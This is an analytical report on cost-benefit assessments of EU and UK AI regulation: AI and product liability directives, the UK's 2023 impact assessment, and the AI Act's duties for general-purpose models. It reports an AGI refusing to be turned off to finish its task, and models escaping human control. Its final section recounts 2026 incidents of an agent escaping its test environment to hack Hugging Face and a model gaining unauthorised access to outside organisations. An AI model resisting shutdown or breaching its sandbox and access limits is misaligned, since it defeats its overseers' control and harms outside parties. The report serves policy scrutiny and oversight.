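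The Commission estimated legal costs separately. Lawyers in 13 member states and the UK estimated what technical experts would charge in cases with and without AI, and the average difference was €4,149. The Commission assumed that option 1 would save victims about half of this, or €2,000 per case, and that defendants would spend €200 to €1,600 more. The estimates varied widely between countries. In Slovakia an expert would cost €400 instead of €300, while in France the bill could reach €75,000.

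These totals exclude harm itself. The Commission assumed that damage and compensation "offset one another in absolute economic terms". If the robot does €100,000 of harm and its operator pays the family €100,000, the payment shifts the loss to the operator without changing the total. This is reasonable for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it leaves out accidents the operator prevents, for example by keeping the sensors clean, because it would have to pay for them. The Commission listed better safety among the benefits but gave no figure, so in the terms used here it named the prevention of harm without bounding or valuing it. At €3.5 million per death, preventing two to five deaths a year would be worth as much as the whole rise in premiums.

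### The Parliament's reassessment and the withdrawal

The European Parliament's research service published a complementary impact assessment in September 2024. Its author, the law professor Philipp Hacker, found that the Commission had explored too few options and had cut its cost-benefit analysis short, especially for strict liability. His criticism of the cost-benefit analysis seems right, because the Commission attributed the same market gain to a law with strict liability as to one without it.

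Hacker proposed extending the directive to general-purpose models and to other "high-impact" systems, such as autonomous vehicles. The Commission had drafted its proposal shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and two of the three measures in option 1 applied only to high-risk systems, so someone harmed by a general-purpose model outside the high-risk categories could not have relied on those two. Hacker also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and cover liability for all software.

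The Commission took up none of this. In its work programme of 11 February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to propose something else. It completed the withdrawal later that year. The stated reason was political, and the Commission did not revise its estimates of costs or benefits.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

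The Product Liability Directive covers thousands of kinds of product, from medicines to cars. Under the 1985 version, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on defective products explains that it was unclear how these rules applied to software and to products that change after sale.

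The Commission considered three ways of widening the law and two ways of making it easier to use:

- **Option 1a:** cover the digital parts of physical products.
- **Option 1b:** also cover software sold on its own if it affects safety.
- **Option 1c:** cover all software, and more types of damage.
- **Option 2a:** ease the burden of proof and relax some limits on claims.
- **Option 2b:** reverse the burden of proof.

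The assessment's preferred choice was a combination of options 1b and 2a. Options 1a, 1b and 1c also adapted the law to repaired and refurbished products, so part of the assessment has nothing to do with AI.

The Commission had more evidence here, because the old law had already led to many court cases, notably over medicines. It compared the benefits of strict liability with two costs, product liability insurance and legal fees. The benefits and costs are partly the same money, because insurers pay compensation out of the premiums they collect from producers. When injured people receive more, producers eventually pay more. Society as a whole benefits mainly if the law leads producers to make safer products or shifts losses to those who can bear them most easily.

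The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft assessment a "positive with reservations" opinion, according to the version the European Commission published. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argued that the Commission had not sufficiently accounted for the changes it was proposing, and that they would increase legal uncertainty for companies selling technology-intensive goods. In its AI liability assessment, the Commission had expected legal uncertainty to fall. Both could be partly right, since companies would know which law applies under common rules, but a broader law may leave them less sure how much they will have to pay.

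The EU adopted the revised directive in October 2024, and it came into force that December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products put on the market after that date, and it now treats software, including AI, as a product.

Under the old law, producers could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a developer whose model failed in a way no one had seen before might have had a good defence. The Commission wanted to narrow this defence so that producers would stay liable for undiscoverable defects in products they had designed to be hard to predict.

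### Losses too large to pay

A liability rule deters a company through the payouts it expects to make. If a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δp, and the accident would do damage D, society gains Δp × D a year. The company and its insurer together save only

Δp × min(D, A + I),

where A is the company's assets and I is its insurance cover.

Suppose a developer has €200 million in assets and €50 million in insurance cover, and its model has some chance of causing €100 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs €10 million a year would reduce that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Expected damage would fall by €100 million a year, ten times the cost of the safeguard. But the developer and its insurer could lose at most €250 million, so their combined expected losses would fall by only €250,000 a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Economists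 call this the judgment-proof problem. It is much less serious for a company worth €500 billion, which could pay for all the damage. But even that company could not pay for a million deaths, valued at €3.5 trillion.

Compulsory insurance can help, but insurers limit what they cover, and a safeguard lowers the premium only if the insurer notices it. Raising the developer's cover from €50 million to €1 billion would increase the joint saving to €1.2 million a year, which is still far below the cost of the safeguard.

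In its AI liability assessment, the European Commission repeatedly noted that a liable company might go bankrupt. It treated this as a problem for victims, who might get nothing, and for start-ups, which one large claim could destroy. It did not discuss how bankruptcy weakens the incentive to be careful, although by its own estimate small and medium-sized firms made up more than 95% of companies in the AI market. When it compared the options, it also did not consider a loss bigger than a company and its insurer could pay. Such a loss barely shows up when premiums are used to measure the cost of liability, because premiums reflect only what insurers have agreed to cover.

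The old product liability directive also let governments cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. At €3.5 million per death, a €70 million cap is reached after 20 deaths, and the producer owes nothing under that law for any further deaths. When the European Commission listed the directive's main features in its assessment, it included the €500 minimum for property damage but not the cap. The new directive does not allow such caps, so the remaining limit is what the producer and its insurers can pay.

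Removing the cap does little to address misuse. The European Commission wrote that victims would not need help explaining how an AI system works if it had only given advice, because the person who acted on the advice would be responsible. This reasoning makes sense when a doctor follows a mistaken diagnosis, since the doctor can be sued and is probably insured. But a terrorist who follows a model's instructions for making a pathogen could not pay for the damage, and the victims would have to prove under ordinary national rules that the developer was also at fault.

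## The UK's 2023 assessment of AI regulation

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, set out a much lighter plan than the EU's. Existing regulators would continue to oversee AI in their own fields, guided by common principles, and businesses would have no new legal duties. The accompanying cost-benefit document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment*, is dated 23 March 2023.

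The department's assessment gave the risk of human extinction from AI as a reason for governments to act, which the European Commission had not done two years earlier. But it left that risk out of its calculations, in which the only monetised benefit is a small rise in the profits of AI companies. On these figures, the government's preferred plan is £351 million worse than doing nothing.

The 2023 assessment was a consultation-stage assessment, which a department publishes to test its ideas before writing a final version. The department said that it could not yet estimate the effects accurately, and that it was giving figures partly to show how it planned to calculate them.

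### The options and their totals

The department compared four options:

- **Option 0:** do nothing. The EU adopts the AI Act as drafted in April 2021, and British firms that sell AI there comply with it.
- **Option 1:** publish principles, such as fairness and transparency, which existing regulators apply if they choose to.
- **Option 2 (preferred):** give those regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, and set up central functions to monitor risks, look out for new ones and help regulators coordinate.
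- **Option 3:** copy the draft EU Act, with a new AI regulator, bans, binding requirements for high-risk systems, and fines.

Option 2 places a duty on regulators but gives them no new powers, so it is weaker than the word "duty" suggests. If a company used AI in a way that seemed unfair but broke no existing law, the regulator could only report the gap to the government, which might then propose a new law.

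The table gives the present value of each option's effects over ten years, in millions of pounds at 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5% a year. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading the new rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Compliance cost | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Profits lost from banned systems | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Cost to government | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
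| Benefit: higher demand for AI | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| **Net present value** | **−167.6** | **−351.1** | **−7,510.1** |

On these figures, doing nothing is best and option 1 is £183.5 million better than option 2. The department chose option 2 anyway, so it must have believed that the benefits it had not priced were worth more than £351 million.

Much of the model came from *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The study compared a future without new AI rules with two alternatives, a central AI regulator and AI rules enforced by existing regulators. It estimated how bans, compliance costs, consumers' trust and investors' uncertainty would change AI companies' revenue. According to the government's summary, Frontier found that a central regulator could cost AI companies £3 billion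 more in revenue between 2023 and 2032 than relying on existing regulators would. That is a little under 2% of the roughly £170 billion in revenue that its projections imply for those years.

However, Frontier's second scenario included bans, binding requirements for high-risk systems and minimum duties for nearly all other AI firms, none of which are in option 2, the plan the government chose. The £3 billion figure therefore comes from comparing two kinds of binding regulation, and doesn't measure how the government's plan would perform.

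### Where £7.5 billion comes from

Compliance makes up 88% of the cost of option 3. To estimate this cost, the department started with 3,269 AI businesses, which develop or sell AI, and 431,671 adopters, which use it in some other line of work. In its worked example for 2023, it used forecasts of 3,388 AI businesses and about 573,000 adopters.

It took the cost per system from the study behind the Commission's assessment, converted to pounds and British wages. A high-risk system would cost £36,981, and any other system that interacts with people £3,305. The department assumed that 8.1% of systems were of the first kind and 39% of the second, which makes the average about £4,280 across all systems. It also assumed that 40% of adopters would have to act, roughly the share that build AI in-house, and that each would pay half as much per system as an AI business. The average adopter has about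 1.05 systems, so the cost to adopters in 2023 is

573,000 × 40% × 1.05 × £4,280 × 50% ≈ £515 million.

The department estimates that the rules would cost £512.8 million for companies that aren't AI businesses but develop their own AI, such as a retailer that has built a tool for forecasting sales. AI businesses would pay another £48.8 million, so the other companies would bear more than nine tenths of the total cost.

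The British cost per high-risk system is six to seven times the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000, although both come from the same study. In the annexes to its report, Frontier Economics explains how it reached a similar figure of £33,906 for small and medium-sized firms. It counted all five of the Act's main requirements, whereas the Commission's headline figure covered three, and halved the result to £13,173 because technology firms already do some of the work. It then added £20,734 for assessment and certification, including outside fees. Under the EU draft, most developers of high-risk systems could check their own compliance, so including these fees for every developer probably overstates the cost of option 3.

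The department also seems to have counted the full cost of each system again every year. It called the £561.6 million for 2023 an annual cost, and its ten-year total is almost twelve times as large. Some of the work would recur, but a developer would not normally have to write all its documents from scratch each year.

The 8.1% share of high-risk systems rests on a rough judgement by government officials. They rated 21 industries as low, medium or high risk, and assumed that the share of high-risk firms was zero in low-risk industries, 20% in medium-risk ones and 40% in high-risk ones. Frontier applied these shares to a count of 3,741 AI firms by industry. More than half of those firms were in information and communication, which includes most software development. Officials had rated that industry low risk, so none of its firms counted as high-risk. If they had rated it medium, the overall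 share would have been 18.8%.

### "No evidence to support this estimate"

The department listed its assumptions in a log and rated the evidence for each as green, amber or red. Four of the cost assumptions are red, with "No evidence to support this estimate" entered as the source:

| Assumption | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI businesses that act | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Adopters that act | 5% | 10% | 40% |
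| Share of the EU unit cost that each pays | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Adopters' cost compared with an AI business's | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the gap between options 2 and 3 comes from these assumptions rather than from data. Under option 3, four times as many adopters act and each pays ten times as much per system, so adopters' costs are forty times higher.

The ranking is still believable, since voluntary principles should cost less than binding law. Even if firms that acted under option 2 paid the full EU unit cost, the option's net present value would be about −£2.2 billion, a loss less than a third as large as option 3's. But the assumptions that keep option 2 cheap also limit what it can achieve. If 90% of adopters do nothing, the principles will not make their systems any safer. The department estimated the cost of the work these firms would avoid, but did not estimate the cost of any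 harm that might follow.

The assessment also counts the profits lost from banning AI systems as a cost to society, but leaves the injuries that the bans prevent out of the total. The department estimated that 3.25% of AI businesses, or 110 firms, would have to close under option 3. At an average revenue of £3.4 million and a 10% profit margin, they would lose £37.1 million in 2023. The systems banned by the draft EU Act include those that manipulate children into harming themselves.

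The costs to government are modest. Under option 2, each of 61 regulators, assumed to have 300 staff on average, would need 0.3% more staff, or 0.9 of a person. The central functions would have another 50 people and cost £5.8 million a year. The regulator in option 3 would have 300 staff.

### Testing the assumptions

The department reran the model with different assumptions. The table shows the net present values that resulted, in millions of pounds.

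| Change | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |
| Fewer firms act | −108.0 | −260.6 | −4,354.2 |
| More firms act | −338.8 | −519.2 | −10,537.3 |
| Twice as many AI systems per firm | −274.9 | −553.0 | −14,174.1 |
| 33% of systems are high-risk | −398.8 | −785.9 | −21,861.1 |
| Trust brings less demand | −199.3 | −382.8 | −7,559.1 |
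| Trust brings more demand | −81.9 | −265.4 | −7,379.0 |

The 33% figure comes from a 2022 survey of European start-ups, a third of which thought the EU Act might class their systems as high-risk. Using this figure increases option 3's loss more than any other test does, nearly tripling it.

The department had no evidence for its assumption that firms would pay 10% of the EU unit cost under options 1 and 2, and it did not test that figure. Because the model is linear, raising it to 20% would give option 2 a loss of £553 million, the same as doubling the number of systems. More importantly, the department did not vary the amount of harm prevented, since the model has no number for it. Every result in the table therefore had to be negative unless the gains from selling more AI exceeded the cost of the rules.

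The department argued that the costs of option 3 might be much higher than estimated, and that this was a reason to reject it. It did not apply the same reasoning to the harms of unregulated AI, which might also be much larger than expected and so be a reason to do more.

### Two million pounds' worth of trust

The only benefit with a monetary value is higher demand for AI. The department reasoned that regulation makes people trust AI more, that people who trust it buy more of it, and that AI companies' profits rise as a result. For options 1 and 2 in 2023, it calculated

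0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million.

The 0.05 is the rise in trust, on a five-point scale, that experts consulted by the government expected. The department assumed trust stood at 4, so regulation would raise it to 4.05. It multiplied the rise by 40% because it thought AI regulation would affect only social risk and security risk, two of the five kinds of risk that research says put buyers off. The 0.12 links a change in perceived risk to people's intention to buy. The last two figures are the AI sector's yearly revenue and its assumed profit margin.

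The 0.12 coefficient comes from a study of online shopping that looked at factors such as website quality. The department rated the figure red and called it a weak assumption. It also multiplied the change in people's stated intention to buy, which is what the coefficient relates to, directly by revenue, as if a one-point rise in intention would double sales. The assessment does not justify that step.

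A second calculation covers the productivity that AI companies could gain if people trusted AI more and so shared more data with them. The department put this gain at £0.1 million in 2023. It estimated that the two effects together are worth £35.9 million over ten years under options 1 and 2, and £56.7 million under option 3, where experts expected trust to rise by 0.08 points. The figure for option 2 ranges from £4.2 million to £121.6 million, depending on how favourable the assumptions are.

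The benefit is the same under options 1 and 2, so it can't explain why the department preferred option 2. It also goes to the companies that sell AI, so a patient who avoids a wrong diagnosis because a regulator intervened adds to it only if someone buys more AI as a result.

In its discussion of benefits, the department said that "a serious negative event involving AI" would be more likely without good regulation. It treated such an event as a threat to sales, because it could lead to boycotts and weaken long-term demand for AI products. It did not estimate that loss either.

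The department also suggested that clearer regulation might lead British businesses to spend another £2 billion to £4 billion a year on AI and related staff by 2025, but it left this much larger figure out of the total. It reached the figure by assuming that regulation would close 10–20% of the gap between its central and optimistic forecasts. Leaving the figure out was sensible, since spending is not a benefit in itself, and including the figure would have made every option except perhaps option 3 look like an obvious success.

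### Extinction as an externality

An externality is an effect of a deal on people who had no part in it, such as factory smoke that drifts over the neighbours. Because neither the factory nor its customers pay for the smoke, the market produces too much of it. Economists treat this as a standard reason for governments to intervene.

In paragraphs 25 to 31, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology applied this idea to AI and described two sorts of externality. The first comes from current systems, which can spread polarising content, widen inequality or use a lot of energy, and so harm people who never chose to use them. The second is the "existential impacts" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. A footnote defines existential risks, following the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk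 at Cambridge, as those that "could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse".

The department described two ways this could happen. Someone might program an AI to do something devastating, or give it a beneficial goal that it finds a destructive way of reaching. Its examples of the second were an AGI that ruins the environment, uses up too many resources, or refuses to be turned off because that would stop it from finishing its task. The last example is a short version of AI safety researchers' long-standing argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. The department cited Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

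The assessment added that many experts expected AGI at some point but disagreed widely about when, and that AGI could also bring large benefits to future generations. It concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate these risks.

This is a clear economic case for including catastrophic risk in the calculation. If extinction is a cost that AI companies impose on everyone else, then lowering the chance of it is a benefit of regulation, just as cleaner air is. But the department did not follow its own argument through. The front page lists the risks of AI as damage to physical and mental health, discrimination, and loss of privacy and rights, so a minister who read only the summary would not have known that the assessment mentioned extinction. When the department later discussed foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT,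 its examples of their risks were racist and sexist bias and false information.

In the table of benefits, lower risk appears as one row, "Reduced AI risks and harms", with a word for each option:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |

Below a similar table of costs, the department explained that its ratings allow comparisons between options within one row but not between different rows. If the same applies to these ratings, nobody can tell whether a "Medium" reduction in harm is worth more than £351 million, or whether it matters more than a "Low" cost elsewhere.

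The row is also listed under benefits to consumers. The table has sections for businesses and consumers but none for the third parties the department had described a few dozen pages earlier. It therefore leaves out people who would die in a catastrophe without ever having bought an AI product. In this report's terms, the department named catastrophic harm but did not bound or value it.

### The harm that got a number

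The department said it did not quantify the reduction in risk because the harms vary greatly with context and because research has not estimated a monetary value for many of them, such as bias. However, it included a case study from Frontier's work that gives a figure for one of these harms.

The starting point is a 2018 estimate that discrimination at work costs the British economy £127 billion. Suppose that AI is responsible for 1% of this, and that regulation makes a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely:

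£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million.

The department reported this as roughly £100 million. It added that tribunals award victims of discrimination between £900 and £42,900 for hurt feelings, depending on how serious the case is.

The department assumed, without claiming to know, that AI causes 1% of workplace discrimination and that regulation would prevent a tenth of it. It could not establish what period the £127 billion covered, because the original report was no longer online. If the figure is for one year, three or four years of savings would cover the whole ten-year loss from option 2, but a single saving of £127 million would cover only about a third of it. The department left the estimate out of its totals and did not say which option would achieve the 10% reduction.

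In the case study, the department multiplied a large harm by two illustrative percentages to give readers a sense of scale. It could have done the same for a cyberattack on the power grid or a pandemic started with AI's help, or calculated how small a reduction in the chance of such an event would justify option 2.

The department had some reason not to put a figure on extinction risk. For discrimination, it had an estimate of the total harm and only had to guess at AI's share. For extinction, it had no agreed probability or value, and almost any guess would have decided the result. That is a good reason to keep a speculative figure out of the headline total, as the department did with its discrimination figure, but a weaker reason not to give readers an illustrative range.

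### Starting small when a mistake may be final

The government argued for option 2 on the grounds that nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. AI was changing quickly, no country had a comprehensive law whose results officials could study, and a rigid statute might soon be out of date. The central functions would monitor how well the principles worked. Where they found a gap in the law, the government would propose a specific change, which the department thought Parliament could pass quickly by international standards. The department acknowledged that there would be some delay between a new risk appearing and a law to deal with it, but judged this "on balance acceptable".

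The department had a good example of the danger of regulating too early in the draft EU Act, which predated ChatGPT and was by then hard to change. Option 3 copied that draft, so it might have done little about the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. Option 3 would therefore not necessarily have come out best even if the assessment had properly valued catastrophic risk. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a journal article on the white paper, also describes leaving AI to sector regulators as promising, since they could develop new approaches suited to their fields.

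Learning from experience works well for ordinary harms. Suppose that a biased recruitment tool costs job applicants £10 million a year, and the government takes three years to notice and change the law. The delay costs £30 million, but the new law prevents the same harm in every later year. But a law passed three years after a pandemic that kills millions is too late for those who died, and after human extinction nobody would be left to learn from the experience.

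In the assessment, the department explained that businesses facing uncertainty often "wait and see" before they invest, because an investment is costly to reverse. The same logic applies to governments, but whether it favours waiting depends on which mistake is harder to undo. Parliament can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, although firms will not get back the money they spent complying with it, and some may have left the country. Nobody can reverse a catastrophe, so for risks of that kind, uncertainty is an argument for acting sooner.

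Carnegie UK's *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* (2024) urged the government to base a long-term approach to AI on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. Applying this principle to every conceivable danger would stop a great deal of useful technology. It is most persuasive where the possible harm is both extreme and permanent.

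Option 2 could still work against such harms if officials acted on warning signs before anyone was harmed. Its central functions included looking ahead for emerging risks, which fits the department's advice in paragraph 31 to build capacity. But the department did not say what warning would lead it to propose a law. Of the nine measures it proposed for judging the framework, most concern investment, adoption, public attitudes and Britain's international standing. Only one concerns harm. It tracks the proportion of citizens who have experienced harm from AI and how severe they think it was, and the department did not yet have data for it. Even with data, the measure would count people only after AI had harmed them, so it would miss a model that could help build a weapon but had not yet done so.

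A regulator that spotted such a danger might also have to wait, because if it needed new powers, it would have to make a separate case for them with a new impact assessment. If that assessment used the same method as this one, it would give the cost of the powers in pounds but rate the danger they were meant to reduce as "Medium" or "High".

The law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote in 2023 that the white paper and its assessment "primarily amount to doing nothing". He also described confusion during the consultation, when reports suggested that the Prime Minister had become more worried about extreme risks and might abandon the white paper's approach. The government had by then set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, enough to fund the central functions in option 2 for about seventeen years at the assessment's figure of £5.8 million a year. Britain built most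 of its capacity to study catastrophic risk outside the plan that the assessment covered.

### The final version

The department promised to replace its weakest assumptions in a final-stage assessment, using evidence from the consultation. For example, it planned to add the results of an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers. With those results, it could have quantified one more consumer harm, but not the risk of catastrophe.

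The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, does not appear to have published an opinion on the 2023 document. The front page has a reference number from the committee, but the space for its opinion is blank. The same page gives the net present value for business as "-£2.1.6m", presumably a misprint for a loss of about £220 million.

The UK government published its response to the consultation in February 2024, with an annex summarising the evidence on the impact assessment. The government did not introduce the duty on regulators before it lost the general election that July, so the bill that would have required a final assessment never reached Parliament. Option 2 would have cost businesses a net £29.7 million a year, nearly three times the £10 million threshold above which a measure now needs an assessment.

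The Labour government that followed said it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models, which would match the risk in paragraphs 25 to 31 much more closely. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced such a bill, so it had not published an impact assessment of one. It is unclear whether it introduced one in 2026.

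## European rules for general-purpose models, adopted without their own assessment

The EU passed a law for the developers of the most powerful AI models while British ministers were still promising one. The AI Act's duties on the developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. These duties are the part of the Act most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, but negotiators added them after the Commission had finished its 2021 impact assessment.

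### How the duties entered the Act

The Commission's proposal largely missed models with no single intended purpose. In December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, national governments meeting in the Council agreed that general-purpose systems that customers could put to high-risk uses would have to meet some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would work out the details later, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. That assessment would cover the later measure, not the governments' own amendment.

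Parliament adopted a stricter text in June 2023. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints the key part, Article 28b, which covered every "foundation model", large or small. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They would also have had to give each model appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life. (A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

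That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on two tiers, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. They dropped the Council's plan for a later impact assessment.

In the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, Parliament and the Council undertook to assess their own substantial amendments "when they consider this to be appropriate and necessary". Each institution decides for itself what counts as substantial, so it can choose not to assess an amendment without breaking the agreement.

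According to the Commission, the Council has never assessed its own amendments, so it almost certainly did not assess these. Parliament does not appear to have published an assessment of Article 28b either, although it did commission one for the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that the 2021 assessment did not cover obligations added during the negotiations. Its main example is a duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI, but the same is true of the duties on general-purpose models.

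### Systemic risk as a legal term

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some exceptions apply to open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

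The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or escape human control.

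Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it includes harms that are not catastrophic, such as widespread discrimination. But it plainly covers catastrophic risk, which the EU's official assessment of the Act omits.

### The Future Society's estimate

There was no official estimate of what the rules would cost. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, produced its own in December 2023, just before the last round of negotiations. It wanted stricter rules than those being negotiated, and it concluded that they would cost developers very little. It estimated the cost of Parliament's Article 28b because this was the most demanding version under discussion.

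The group counted three costs. The first is internal testing. The group assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff for three months. Two would be researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary it could find in a relevant job advertisement, and three would be legal and operations staff on €200,000. The total is about €362,500. More capable models are harder to test, so the group lengthened the work by a third for each tenfold increase in training computation.

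The second cost is outside evaluation. For most models, the group assumed one month of work, with ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fees and some help from the developer's staff, for a total of roughly €92,000. It expected 10% of models at 10^24 operations to fail and need a second evaluation, rising to 50% at 10^25, 75% at the size of GPT-4 and 90% at 10^26. For the largest models, it assumed a more stringent, three-month evaluation.

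The third is a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality-management system. The table shows the costs under these assumptions, in thousands of euros unless otherwise stated.

| | 10^24 | 10^25 | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 363 | 483 | 508 | 644 |
| Outside evaluation | 101 | 138 | 161 | 410 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
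| **Total per model** | **824** | **981** | **1,028** | **1,414** |
| Investment per model (€ million) | 61 | 234 | 457 | 1,993 |
| Published share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The Future Society counted ten private-sector models worldwide trained with more than 10^24 operations. At these prices, compliance for all ten would have cost about €9 million, compared with the Commission's estimate of €100 million to €500 million for one year's high-risk systems.

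Several assumptions push the estimate up. The salaries are from San Francisco, and the group says European ones are usually half as high or less. The documentation figure also looks too high. The group took €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation from the Commission's 2021 assessment, but that is close to the cost of meeting all five of the Act's main requirements. Documentation alone came to €4,390.

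The percentages, on the other hand, look lower than they otherwise would because the group divided by a very large investment figure for each model. It counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware used in training, although a developer can reuse them. If GPT-4 used up a fifth of its hardware's working life, the investment falls from €457 million to about €126 million, and the share rises from 0.22% to 0.8%. The group also assumed €41 million in staff costs for every model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. A smaller firm that spent €10 million on staff for a 10^24 model would face a share of about 2.8% instead of 1.34%, though the shares remain small with either adjustment.

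A much bigger problem is that The Future Society counted only the cost of a second evaluation when a model failed the first, and assumed the model would always pass the second. It included no cost for retraining the model, releasing it late or never releasing it.

At 10^26 operations, 90% of models would need another three-month evaluation, an average delay of 2.7 months. If investors want a return of 10% a year, tying up €1.99 billion for that long costs about €45 million, more than thirty times the group's entire estimate for such a model. Compliance costs would then rise from 0.07% to 2.3% of the investment. If the law permanently kept 1% of models off the market, the expected loss would be another €20 million per model.

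These figures are rough. A developer can reduce the cost of a delay by training its next model on the same chips while it waits, but it may also lose customers to a faster rival. Some of the delay would happen even without a law. OpenAI, for example, said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

Testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe mainly when it leads a developer to fix, delay or withhold a dangerous model, and the group left the cost of these steps out of its estimate. If the evaluations never changed a release, the estimate of about €1 million per model might be right, but the rule would prevent very little. A fair comparison with the benefits of safer models has to include the cost of changing releases.

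### The code of practice and what companies already do

The Act describes the duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a more detailed code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It calls for them to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

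Four months after the code came out, the European Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act, because most of its rules did not yet apply and the rest had only just started. The Future Society's estimate cannot provide a reliable figure because it was based on an earlier text. It also omits the cost of cybersecurity, which Article 28b of that text required. Protecting a model from theft could easily cost more than employing five extra staff for three months.

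How much of the code's cost is new depends on what developers would do without it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, compares the code's safety and security measures with quotations about companies' own practices. It lists separately the measures for which it found fewer than three relevant quotations. These measures are a sensible place to look for new costs, because few companies seem to have announced anything similar.

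The opposite inference is weaker, because a company that publicly describes a practice may spend a lot or a little on it, may have started it in anticipation of the law, and may later stop. Suppose a developer spends €20 million a year on work the code describes. If it would do 80% of that work without a law, the compliance cost is €4 million. If competition would otherwise have pushed it to drop half the work, the compliance cost is €10 million, but the law is also preventing a much larger fall in safety. Supporters who argue that the code costs little because companies already follow it are therefore also conceding that it has little effect for now.

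### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is €600 million, over four hundred times The Future Society's highest estimate of the cost of compliance per model. Procedural rules followed on 10 August. They cover how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

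Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments they cannot break out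 of. In September, a Commission spokesman had already said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

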